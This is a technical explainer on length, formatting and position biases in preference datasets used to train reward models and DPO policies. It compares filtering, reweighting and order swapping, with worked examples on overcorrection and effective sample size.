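# Debiasing preference datasets by reweighting, swapping or filtering pairs, and what each strategy costs in data

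## Preference pairs, reward models and three ways to repair the data

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, according to which somebody judged better. Developers use these pairs to tune large language models after the initial training, since comparing two responses is much easier than writing a rule for a good one. The labels often reflect something besides quality. Longer responses win more often than shorter ones, as do responses with bullet lists or bold type, and some judges favor whichever response they saw first. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label but gives no reason to prefer the response. Debiasing a preference dataset means changing the pairs, or their influence on training, so that the tuned model relies less on such a feature.

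The labels come from several sources. In the simplest case, a person reads a prompt with two answers and picks one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses one dataset labelled this way and two labelled by other means. WebGPT holds 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, labelled by human annotators. Stack holds pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. In RLCD, a set of 40,000 dialogue pairs, a model wrote both responses, and the one written under a prompt with added words like "generate unhelpful outputs" was automatically labelled as rejected.

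A language model can also replace the annotator. This judge model reads the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. The win rate of a response, or of the system that wrote it, is the share of these comparisons it wins. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) analyses this measure. Some datasets use grades instead of direct comparisons. For UltraFeedback, according to *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 graded four responses per prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average grade decided which response won.

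### From pairs to scores

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the network so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that the chosen response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

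$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

The difference $m$ is called the margin. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and training minimises its average over all pairs.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports one public reward model's scores for three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. Suppose the correct sentence is the chosen response and the long false one is the rejected response. The margin is 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18, the model's probability for the right outcome is σ(−0.18) = 0.455, and the loss is −log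 0.455 = 0.787. If the short false sentence is the rejected response instead, the margin is 0.01 and the loss is 0.688, barely below the 0.693 that a coin toss would give.

Pairs that the model misranks also affect its training more than pairs it already ranks correctly, because the slope of the loss with respect to the margin m has size σ(−m). That size is 0.545 for the misranked pair above and only 0.12 for a pair ranked correctly with a margin of 2.

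### From scores to a policy

The language model that developers want to improve goes by the name of policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy $\pi$ writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the policy close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

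$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, go through the algebra. The objective above has an exact solution, and solving it backwards expresses the reward as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of the other, so the margin becomes

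$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

and DPO minimises the same loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, directly over the policy. Both routes thus start from a sum over the same pairs. A flaw in the pairs reaches the policy either way, and a change to the pairs can help on both.

### The bias in the labels and in the models

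Singhal and colleagues tested how well length alone explains the labels by always choosing the longer response. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, drew eight responses per prompt, and computed the correlation between score and length within each group. The last column gives the mean length of the policy's outputs before and after PPO.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer response chosen | Correlation of score with length | Tokens before and after PPO |
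|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack | upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD | prompts | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

The models show a strong correlation even though the tilt in the data is mild. WebGPT has the weakest tilt but the highest correlation.

Newer data look much the same. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found that the shorter response won in 40.3% of 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. The preference for longer responses is stronger when the lengths are far apart. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, Ferrara and colleagues found that the longer response won 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) used a regression that held constant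 the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position, and found that length still had the strongest association with people's choices.

Formatting shows a similar pattern. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when only one of two responses in the Skywork preference data used list-style structure, that response won 65.5% of the time. As a judge, GPT-4 favored bold type more strongly than people did. In the AlpacaEval comparisons that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, 42.8% of the responses GPT-4 preferred contained bold type, against 16.8% of those it rejected. For human votes on Arena, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%.

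Not every labeller favours longer responses. *PIKA* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset labelled by a reward model, in which chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than rejected ones and the correlation between score and length was 0.31. The longest of five candidates won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 picked the longer answer in 49.4% of 1,135 benchmark pairs of unequal length, and the longer answer was correct in 49.9%. That is almost no net length preference, though benchmark pairs have a settled right answer and everyday comparisons often don't. A better judge doesn't correct the human labels already in circulation, and reward models still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score in a recent 8-billion-parameter model.

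Why does a mild tilt grow? Round numbers help. Take 10,000 preference pairs in which the two responses always differ in length, and let the longer response win 6,000 times. The remaining 4,000 are counterexample pairs, pairs in which the response with the spurious feature lost. Now picture a reward model whose only input is which response is longer. All it can learn is a bonus $b$ for length, and its total loss is

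$$-6000 \log \sigma(b) - 4000 \log \sigma(-b)$$

which is smallest where σ(b) = 0.6, that is, at b = log(6000/4000) = 0.405. As a forecast this is perfect, since the model gives the longer response a 60% chance and the longer response wins 60% of the time. As a ranking it is dreadful. The longer response scores higher in every single pair, and a policy trained on the scores will collect the bonus wherever it can.

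Real reward models also respond to content, so the bonus competes with quality. It decides the outcome when the model can't detect a difference in quality, which seems to be most of the time. When Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training, they found that most margins stayed near zero, while the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, followed length. Their WebGPT model agreed with 61.5% of the labels, not much better than the length rule's 55.7%. Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can make a reward model favor lists. A model trained on data without lists scored the list version of a response higher in 51% of test pairs. Adding pairs with the list version marked as chosen, which made up 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%.

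DPO also passes on the bias in the preference data. Ferrara and colleagues report that DPO on MultiPref lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by 96 tokens and those of an 8-billion-parameter model by 68.

### Three repairs, and a fourth operation with a confusing name

**Filtering** removes pairs from the training set, either by a rule or by randomly subsampling the kind that is too common. The remaining pairs keep their original weight, but any information about quality in the removed pairs is lost.

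**Reweighting** keeps all the pairs but assigns each one a weight before training. The model then minimises $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of pair $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In the running example, weights above 1 on the 4,000 counterexample pairs would shrink the length bonus. Giving a pair a weight of 0 would amount to filtering it out.

**Order swap** means showing the judge or annotator the same two responses in reverse order. If the verdict changes, it depended on position, and the dataset's builders can discard the label or record a tie.

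Filtering and reweighting can target any feature that a program can measure in the responses, while order swapping addresses only position. None of the three is guaranteed to work. When Singhal and colleagues subsampled RLCD until the lengths balanced, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

"Swapping" can also mean label reversal, which changes the content of the data, whereas an order swap only checks it. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", response A is "Canberra", and response B is a paragraph praising Sydney. A judge who saw A first chose A. In an order swap, the judge sees B first and chooses again. If the judge still picks Canberra, the label has passed the check and stays the same. Label reversal marks B as the preferred response without consulting a judge, so a reward model trained on that pair learns the opposite preference. Reversal can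 still be useful for creating counterexample pairs where the data have too few.

### How to tell whether a repair worked

Residual bias is how much the trained model still relies on the spurious feature after the correction. Researchers measure it in three main ways, which can give conflicting results.

The correlation between score and feature is the easiest measure to compute, because it needs only a set of responses and their scores. The figures of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 above are of this type. Its weakness is that features are often correlated with each other. Longer answers may also contain more facts, in which case a model that rewards facts will show a correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues computed the correlation within each group of responses to one prompt and then averaged over the groups, which is not comparable with a single correlation across a whole benchmark.

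A cleaner test compares responses that differ only in the feature. Zhang and colleagues took responses with a given pattern, such as bold type, removed the pattern, and measured how often a model favoured the original, counting a tie as half a win. They made 200 pairs per pattern and treated a score of 50% as unbiased. The well-known reward model FsfairX-Llama-3-8B scored 95.5% for bold. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add the feature to a response, then rewrite the result without it, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. They also collected human judgments on the same pairs and measured bias as distance from the human rate instead of from 50%. Their reward models strongly favoured lists, but human annotators did so at about the same rate, so the models show little bias on lists by this measure and a strong bias when compared with 50%.

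RM-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether reward models favor style over correctness. It has 1,327 prompts from chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

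| Right response | Wrong one concise | Wrong one detailed | Wrong one detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favors the right response on the Easy split, neither response on the Normal split, and the wrong response on the Hard split. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on unmodified Skywork data and got 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

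A successful repair should raise the Hard score without badly lowering the Normal one. The Easy score will probably fall somewhat, since part of it came from the style cue. However, the benchmark does not test style alone. In the chat portion, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406, so a model that favours the long answer there may be responding to its length or to the additional information it contains.

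## When a regularity in the labels is an error

If longer responses win 60% of the time, some of those wins may be deserved. A long answer can win because the annotator mistook padding for effort or because it covers a point the short answer missed, and the label is the same in both cases. Before changing the data, a developer has to decide what the labels would look like without the error. There are at least three ways to define error-free labels, and they give different results even in ordinary cases.

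### Three definitions of an unbiased dataset

**Overall balance** means that the response with the feature wins half the time. For length, this means the longer response wins half of all pairs. Checking this takes only the labels and word counts. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) examines a stricter condition, proposed by Gardner and colleagues in 2021, that no single word should help to predict the label.

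**Balance at equal quality** means that the longer response wins half of the pairs in which both responses are equally good. Checking this requires a measure of quality other than the labels.

**Invariance** means that changing only the feature never changes the label. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people's preferences are invariant in this sense. To test this assumption, someone has to change only that feature in a response and collect a new label.

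Invariance to length implies balance at equal quality, because if length has no effect, the longer of two equally good responses wins half the time. The converse is false, since annotators might favor long answers to coding questions and short ones in casual chat, and the two biases could cancel out overall.

Whether a word is correlated with the label doesn't determine whether changing that word would change the label, as Eisenstein shows with restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although changing the dish in a sentence would not change its sentiment. The word "wasn't" could appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, yet deleting it from a sentence would reverse the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that counting is not enough to identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task.

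### Three test cases

Suppose the longer answer in a pair wins and contains more correct facts. Under overall balance, its win counts toward a surplus of wins for longer answers that another pair has to offset. Balance at equal quality excludes the pair because the answers differ in quality, which seems right. Invariance also gives the right result in principle, but it is hard to test because shortening the answer to match the other's length usually removes facts too.

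Hu and colleagues separated word count from the amount of information by having GPT-4 judge variants of its own answers. Detailed versions beat the originals, and the originals beat concise versions. But an answer pasted three times over lost to the single copy more often than it won, so GPT-4 was not rewarding word count itself, at least in this crude test. In ordinary responses, the amount of information rose with word count, so the labels alone can't separate the two.

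Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, came closer to testing invariance. They had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen response longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meaning similar. Most of their ordinary reward models scored no more than 60% on these pairs.

If a prompt asks for a one-line reply, a three-paragraph answer is worse because it is long, and adding a paragraph to the short answer should change the label. Strict invariance to length is therefore the wrong target for this prompt. Overall balance is also a poor target, because a dataset can reach it without any biased label being corrected. If 2,000 such pairs, all won by the shorter response, were added to the running example, longer and shorter responses would each win 6,000 pairs, and the dataset would pass with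 its biased labels unchanged.

The last case pairs a full answer with a short refusal. If the question is harmless, the full answer should win because it answers the question. Padding the refusal with more apologies wouldn't change the label, so the label satisfies invariance. But the pair still adds to the count of wins for longer responses, and reweighting by length has harmed pairs like this in practice.

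A qualified form of invariance handles all three cases. For a given prompt, changing a response's length without changing anything the prompt makes relevant should not change the label. One can then check a sample for balance at equal quality, provided the measure of quality doesn't share the bias. That condition is hard to meet. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a 2026 post about the work of Moya and colleagues, a reader objects that nobody has access to true quality, only to a hasty judgment and a more careful one. The respondent concedes that a repair can't improve on the careful judgment. If the careful judge also overrates length, the longer response is slightly worse in the pairs it scores as equal, and an even split among those pairs would preserve the bias.

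### How an even split overcorrects

In the running example, the longer response won 6,000 of 10,000 pairs. Suppose it should have won only 5,500. Its 60% win rate in the labels is then five percentage points too high. Filtering to an even split, by removing 2,000 of those wins, lowers the rate to 50%, which is five points too low.

Most of the removed pairs are also correctly labeled. If 500 of the 6,000 wins by longer responses are mistakes, removing 2,000 of those wins at random takes out about 167 mistakes and 1,833 correct labels. The other 333 mistakes stay in the data, and the removal of correct wins offsets them.

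Why, then, do people balance datasets at all? The argument has four steps:

1. Length is not a reason to prefer a response.
2. In the pairs collected, longer responses are no better than shorter ones.
3. Accurate labels would therefore split evenly, and any surplus for longer responses is error.
4. A model trained on an even split will not rely on length.

The third step follows from the first two, but those two have problems. The claim that longer responses are no better is a factual claim about a particular dataset, and it is false wherever longer responses usually contain more correct content. A defender of balancing could reply that a rough correction is good enough, because a policy will exploit a bonus for length without limit, whereas a small penalty seems harmless. Experiments on query-dependent length preference are relevant to both this reply and the claim that length is never a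 reason to prefer a response.

### Queries for which length matters

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the query. A request to explain something "like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer, they suggest, while a question about what gives garlic its spice calls for a direct one. Their reward model computes three quantities from a shared network: a quality score $q(x,y)$, a length score $l(x,y)$ and a weight $p(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. The total is

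$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,l(x,y)$$

During training, an extra loss term pushes the correlation between the quality score and token count towards zero and raises the correlation between the length score and token count. The prompt then determines how much of the length score to add back.

On WebGPT, they compared this model with one trained on the original data and one trained on data balanced so that length differences were symmetric in bins of ten tokens. They also ran PPO against each reward model, starting from a policy whose answers had a mean length of 198.

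| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors where the longer response won | Errors where the shorter response won | Mean answer length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| Prompt-dependent length | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Balancing overcorrected the bias toward longer responses into a bias toward shorter ones. The reward model trained on balanced data made more errors on pairs where the longer response had won than on pairs where the shorter one had, and the policy trained against it ended with answers well below the starting length. A policy can therefore exploit a penalty as readily as a bonus, which weakens the argument that a small penalty is harmless. The effect of balancing also can't be predicted from the method alone, since Singhal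 and colleagues balanced RLCD and the correlation with length barely changed.

The table gives less support than it seems to for the claim that some queries properly call for length, because Bu and colleagues classify a pair as "length-sensitive" whenever the longer response won. The split therefore depends on the label, not the query. The accuracy column also depends on the labels. If the held-out labels share the training labels' preference for longer responses, a model that loses this preference scores lower, whether or not the preference was an error. With two other base models, the prompt-dependent version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 63.3% against 64.5% for Llama-3-8B and 62.9% against 63.3% for Vicuna-13B.

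Other results from the same work don't depend on that split. The correlation between human ratings and length differed across forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and the prompt-dependent model's reliance on length matched those differences more closely than the alternatives' did. When GPT-4o compared answers from the trained policies, it preferred the prompt-dependent policy to the one trained on original data in 37% of cases and the reverse in 28%. The corresponding figures for the balanced policy were 25% and 45%. However, GPT-4o may be somewhat biased toward longer answers, and the balanced policy wrote the shortest ones.

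Cai and colleagues also consider it "not always reasonable" to separate length from quality, because a prompt may specify a length. Their experiments suggest that ordinary reward models make little use of such instructions. When they replaced each prompt with an unrelated one or with the words "empty prompt", their models kept the same preference in 85% to 92% of pairs. If a model's preferences hardly depend on the prompt, they can't reflect the length it specifies. So the labels' tilt toward longer responses may be partly legitimate, but the model learns from it to prefer longer text whatever the prompt says.

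### Two routes to a spurious feature

The last step of the argument, that a model trained on an even split will not rely on length, fails for a different reason. Moya and colleagues derive the weight that training gives to a spurious feature when data are unlimited. Their result covers any number of features, but two are enough here. For each pair, let $\Delta c$ be the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $\Delta s$ be the same difference in length. Write $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ for the averages of these differences over the dataset. As long as margins stay small, a straight line approximates the logistic curve well, and the weight on length is

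$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta c^2]\,\mu_s - \mathbb{E}[\Delta c\,\Delta s]\,\mu_c}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta s^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta c\,\Delta s]^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty strength from DPO. The number of pairs appears nowhere in the formula, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

The numerator gives length a weight in two ways. The **average difference** $\mu_s$ adds weight because chosen responses are longer than rejected ones. The **correlation with quality**, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta c\,\Delta s]$, gives length a weight even when $\mu_s$ is zero. This term has a minus sign, so it penalizes length if longer responses tend to be better.

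Moya and colleagues prove that if either route is open, the weight on length is nonzero unless the two terms cancel. This exception matters because it includes the case where the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with quality as the only input and the reward model can measure quality fully. In that case, the exact loss is smallest with no weight on length, and the average difference is just what one would expect from the correlation with quality. Balancing removes the average difference, so nothing offsets the correlation.

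In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs, the labels are unbiased: the better response wins 75% of the time, equally good responses split evenly, and length itself has no effect. Longer responses win 5,500 pairs because they are better more often than they are worse. Filtering to an even split removes 1,000 of those wins at random.

| Which response is better | Longer won, before | Shorter won, before | Longer won, after | Shorter won, after |
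|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 3,750 | 1,250 | 3,068 | 1,250 |
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 | 818 | 1,000 |
| The shorter one | 750 | 2,250 | 614 | 2,250 |
| All pairs | 5,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |

Before filtering, a model that scores both quality and length fits every row with a quality weight of log 3 = 1.10 and a length weight of zero. Filtering multiplies the odds for the longer response by 9/11 in every row, so the quality weight stays at 1.10 but the length weight becomes log(9/11) = −0.20. (The straight-line formula, with $\beta$ = 1, gives −0.16.) The dataset is now balanced overall, but filtering has introduced a bias against length that the original data didn't have, and among equally good responses the longer one wins only 45% of the time.

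That penalty is as harmful as a bonus of the same size by the measure of reliance on a spurious feature in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026). The measure squares the part of the margin that comes from the feature and averages over pairs, so the sign doesn't matter. According to the post on tie training, adding too many counterexample pairs makes the model penalise the feature. Training on ties only pushes the feature's weight towards zero, not past it.

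The labels in the running example do contain a bias. Suppose the annotators gave length a bonus that raised the longer responses' wins from 5,500 to 6,000. That bonus would be about 0.25. Filtering to 4,000 wins on each side lowers the length weight by log(6000/4000) = 0.405, which turns the bonus into a penalty of about 0.15, a smaller error in the opposite direction.

An even split can keep the length weight at zero. If a developer removes 2,000 pairs at random from the top row of the unbiased table, regardless of which response won, that row holds 2,250 wins for the longer response and 750 for the shorter, the reverse of the bottom row. The total is then 4,000 to 4,000, and longer and shorter responses are equally good on average. But this requires knowing which response in each pair is better without relying on the label, and a developer who knew that would have little need for the repair.

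Real reward models measure quality only partly. A model that cannot check facts may use length as a proxy for accuracy. If its only input is which response is longer, it learns a bonus of log(5500/4500) = 0.20 for the longer response from the unbiased table, and balancing removes that bonus. Balancing therefore helps a model that can't recognize quality but harms one that can. Most models are presumably somewhere in between, and the same dataset may need a different correction as models improve.

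Moya and colleagues tested the prediction on invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size tracked quality almost perfectly in the training data. A one-billion-parameter model trained with DPO chose the better hotel 92% of the time when this pattern held, 74% when the irrelevant details were unrelated to quality and 64% when the pattern reversed. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under the reversed pattern stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Length is unlikely to track quality as closely in ordinary preference data as the irrelevant details did in the hotel data, so a developer would probably see smaller drops.

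### What balancing can't separate

A further objection comes from work on text classification. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from features that matter in combination with others. They tested both kinds on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant feature was "!!", added to the end of some examples, and the relevant one was the share of words the two sentences have in common. They balanced the labels within groups defined by each feature, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was about the same in both groups for "!!" but differed widely for shared words, even though the training labels showed no correlation with the feature. Erasing information about shared words from the model's internal representation sharply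 reduced accuracy.

Length in preference data resembles both features. Padding is like the exclamation marks, because a model can ignore it without losing useful information. Coverage is more like the shared words, because whether extra material helps depends on the question and on whether the material is true. Balancing by token count does not distinguish padding from coverage.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that balancing single features doesn't balance their combinations. A preference dataset could be balanced on length and on lists while long responses with lists still win most of their comparisons. Balancing the combinations too would remove this pattern, but carried far enough it would also remove the information about quality. In the hotel-free table above, balancing length separately within each row would leave every row at 50%. The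 labels would then be random, and a reward model could learn nothing about quality from them. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization, but they object to treating a fully balanced dataset as the goal.

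## How filtering and weighting change sample size and variance

Fully or partly balancing a dataset reduces its effective sample size. The reduction depends on how lopsided the labels are and on whether the developer removes the surplus pairs or gives them less weight. (An order swap instead requires a second judgment of every pair.) In a dataset of $n$ preference pairs, let $p > 1/2$ be the share in which the response with the spurious feature is preferred. These $pn$ pairs are the majority pairs, and the $(1-p)n$ pairs in which the other response is preferred are the counterexample pairs.

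### What each repair keeps

Balanced subsampling, the simplest form of filtering, keeps every counterexample pair and an equal number of majority pairs chosen at random. The number left is

$$n_{\text{filter}} = 2(1-p)\,n$$

Reweighting keeps all $n$ pairs. To balance the two groups, it multiplies the loss of each majority pair by $\frac{1}{2p}$ and the loss of each counterexample pair by $\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$, which gives each group a total weight of $n/2$. In the running example, where $p$ = 0.6, the weights are 0.83 and 1.25, so the 6,000 majority pairs and the 4,000 counterexample pairs each have a total weight of 5,000.

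These 10,000 weighted pairs give a less precise result than 10,000 equally weighted ones, because random errors in the heavier pairs have more influence. To measure the loss, suppose that each pair supplies one measurement, and that the measurements are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$. Their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. The plain average of $m$ measurements has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two variances are equal when

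$$m = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

and this $m$ is the effective sample size. Balancing weights add up to $n$, and their squares add up to $\frac{n}{4p(1-p)}$, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = 4p(1-p)\,n$$

Weighting therefore retains $2p$ times as much as filtering. For a dataset of 10,000 pairs:

| Share won by the response with the feature | Pairs left after filtering | Weights (majority, counterexample) | Effective sample size after weighting |
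|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8,000 (80%) | 0.83, 1.25 | 9,600 (96%) |
| 0.9 | 2,000 (20%) | 0.56, 5 | 3,600 (36%) |
| 0.99 | 200 (2%) | 0.51, 50 | 396 (about 4%) |

Most length biases in real datasets fall near the top of this table. In WebGPT, the longer response won 55.7% of the time, so filtering would keep 89% of the pairs and weighting would keep the equivalent of 99%. In the MultiPref pairs with a large gap in length, the longer response won 73% of the time, so filtering would keep 54% and weighting the equivalent of 79%.

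The advantage of weighting never quite reaches a factor of two. A balanced average is half the average of the majority pairs plus half the average of the counterexample pairs, so in the running example its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\left(\frac{1}{6000} + \frac{1}{4000}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{9600}$$

Filtering cuts the majority group to 4,000 pairs, which changes the first fraction to 1/4000 and the variance to $\sigma^2/8000$. A larger majority group can shrink the first fraction almost to zero but does not change the second, so the effective sample size after weighting is always less than four times the number of counterexample pairs. With 100 counterexample pairs, it stays below 400 no matter how many majority pairs the developer collects.

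Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) study undersampling, which means discarding surplus majority data, in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*. They prove that for a broad class of classification problems, no algorithm beats undersampling in the worst case unless the training and test distributions overlap heavily or the algorithm uses extra knowledge about how they differ. In an experiment, they also found that the number of minority examples limited the accuracy of neural networks trained with methods designed for imbalanced data. The worst-case result is consistent with the factor of $2p$, because such results usually concern how fast error falls as data accumulate, and a factor of at most two in the sample size doesn't change that rate.

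### Where the effective sample size misleads

The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish discussed it in 1965 in terms of the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, gives Kish's approximation of the design effect as 1 plus the relative variance of the weights, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. In the running example, the relative variance is 0.0417, and 10,000/1.0417 is again 9,600.

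Spencer points out that Kish's approximation assumes the weights are unrelated to the quantity of interest, in which case an unweighted estimate would do as well or better. In preference data, the weights depend on which response won, so they are related to anything that differs between majority and counterexample pairs. For an estimated total, Spencer's correction multiplies Kish's factor by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcome and the chance of selection, and adds a term proportional to the relative variance of the weights. The true loss can therefore be smaller or larger than Kish's factor suggests.

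Weighting can even reduce variance. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, studied surveys that give extra weight to groups whose members seldom answer. If the groups differ in both response rate and outcome, weighting reduces bias and tends to reduce variance. If they differ only in response rate, weighting adds roughly the variance that Kish's formula predicts and removes no bias. The length-only reward model from the running example is an extreme case of reduced variance. Balancing weights computed from the data make its length bonus exactly zero in every sample, so the bonus has no variance, although Kish's formula gives a 4% loss.

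Survey analysts commonly apply one set of weights to every question, accepting that this makes some estimates noisier. Little and Vartivarian suggest using the weights only for outcomes where they reduce the estimated error. A developer who trains a reward model with one weight per pair can't do this, because the weights that correct the model's preference for long answers also affect what it learns about other qualities, such as whether code runs. For those qualities, the weights may add noise without correcting any bias.

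Equal variance is another assumption that can fail. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* mentions business surveys, where some industries vary much more than others and unequal weights can be efficient. In preference data, the loss could instead exceed the formula's figure if annotators disagree more about counterexample pairs than about majority pairs, because balancing would put extra weight on the noisier labels.

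Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, list further defects in the formula for effective sample size. The formula always gives a number between 1 and $n$, even for an estimate with infinite variance. It gives the same number for every quantity being estimated, although one set of weights can estimate one average well and another very badly. It also depends only on the weights, so $n$ equally weighted copies of a single example have an effective sample size of $n$.

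Repeated data can inflate the sample size of a preference dataset. Four graded responses to one prompt can form six pairs, which count as six even though they share text and grades. A developer could also balance the running example by duplicating 2,000 of the counterexample pairs. The formula gives 12,000 for the enlarged file. If each original pair is counted once and the duplicated pairs get a weight of 2, it gives 9,000, which is less than balancing weights achieve.

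### From averages to trained models

A reward model is more complicated than an average, but a similar quantity appears in the theory of learning from weighted data. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, analyzes training on data from one distribution for use on another. An importance weight is an example's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the source. Balancing weights fit this definition because majority pairs make up half of the balanced target and a share $p$ of the source.

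Consider a model fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each misranked pair and 0 for the rest. Let $R$ be its expected loss on the target, $\hat R_w$ its weighted average loss on $n$ examples, and $M$ the largest possible weight. Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R_w + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}$$

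For balancing weights, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is $\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$, so the square root simplifies to $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n_{\text{eff}}}$. With 10,000 pairs, $p$ = 0.99 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the square root is 0.123 with weighting and 0.173 with filtering. The last term is 0.010 either way, because it depends only on the number of counterexample pairs. At $p$ = 0.6, the square root is 0.025 with weighting and 0.027 with filtering, so the choice hardly matters.

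Random filtering corresponds to rejection sampling, an older technique that keeps each example with probability proportional to its weight. Cortes and colleagues call it wasteful because it needs $M$ examples on average for each one it keeps. With $M$ = 1.25, it keeps about 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs.

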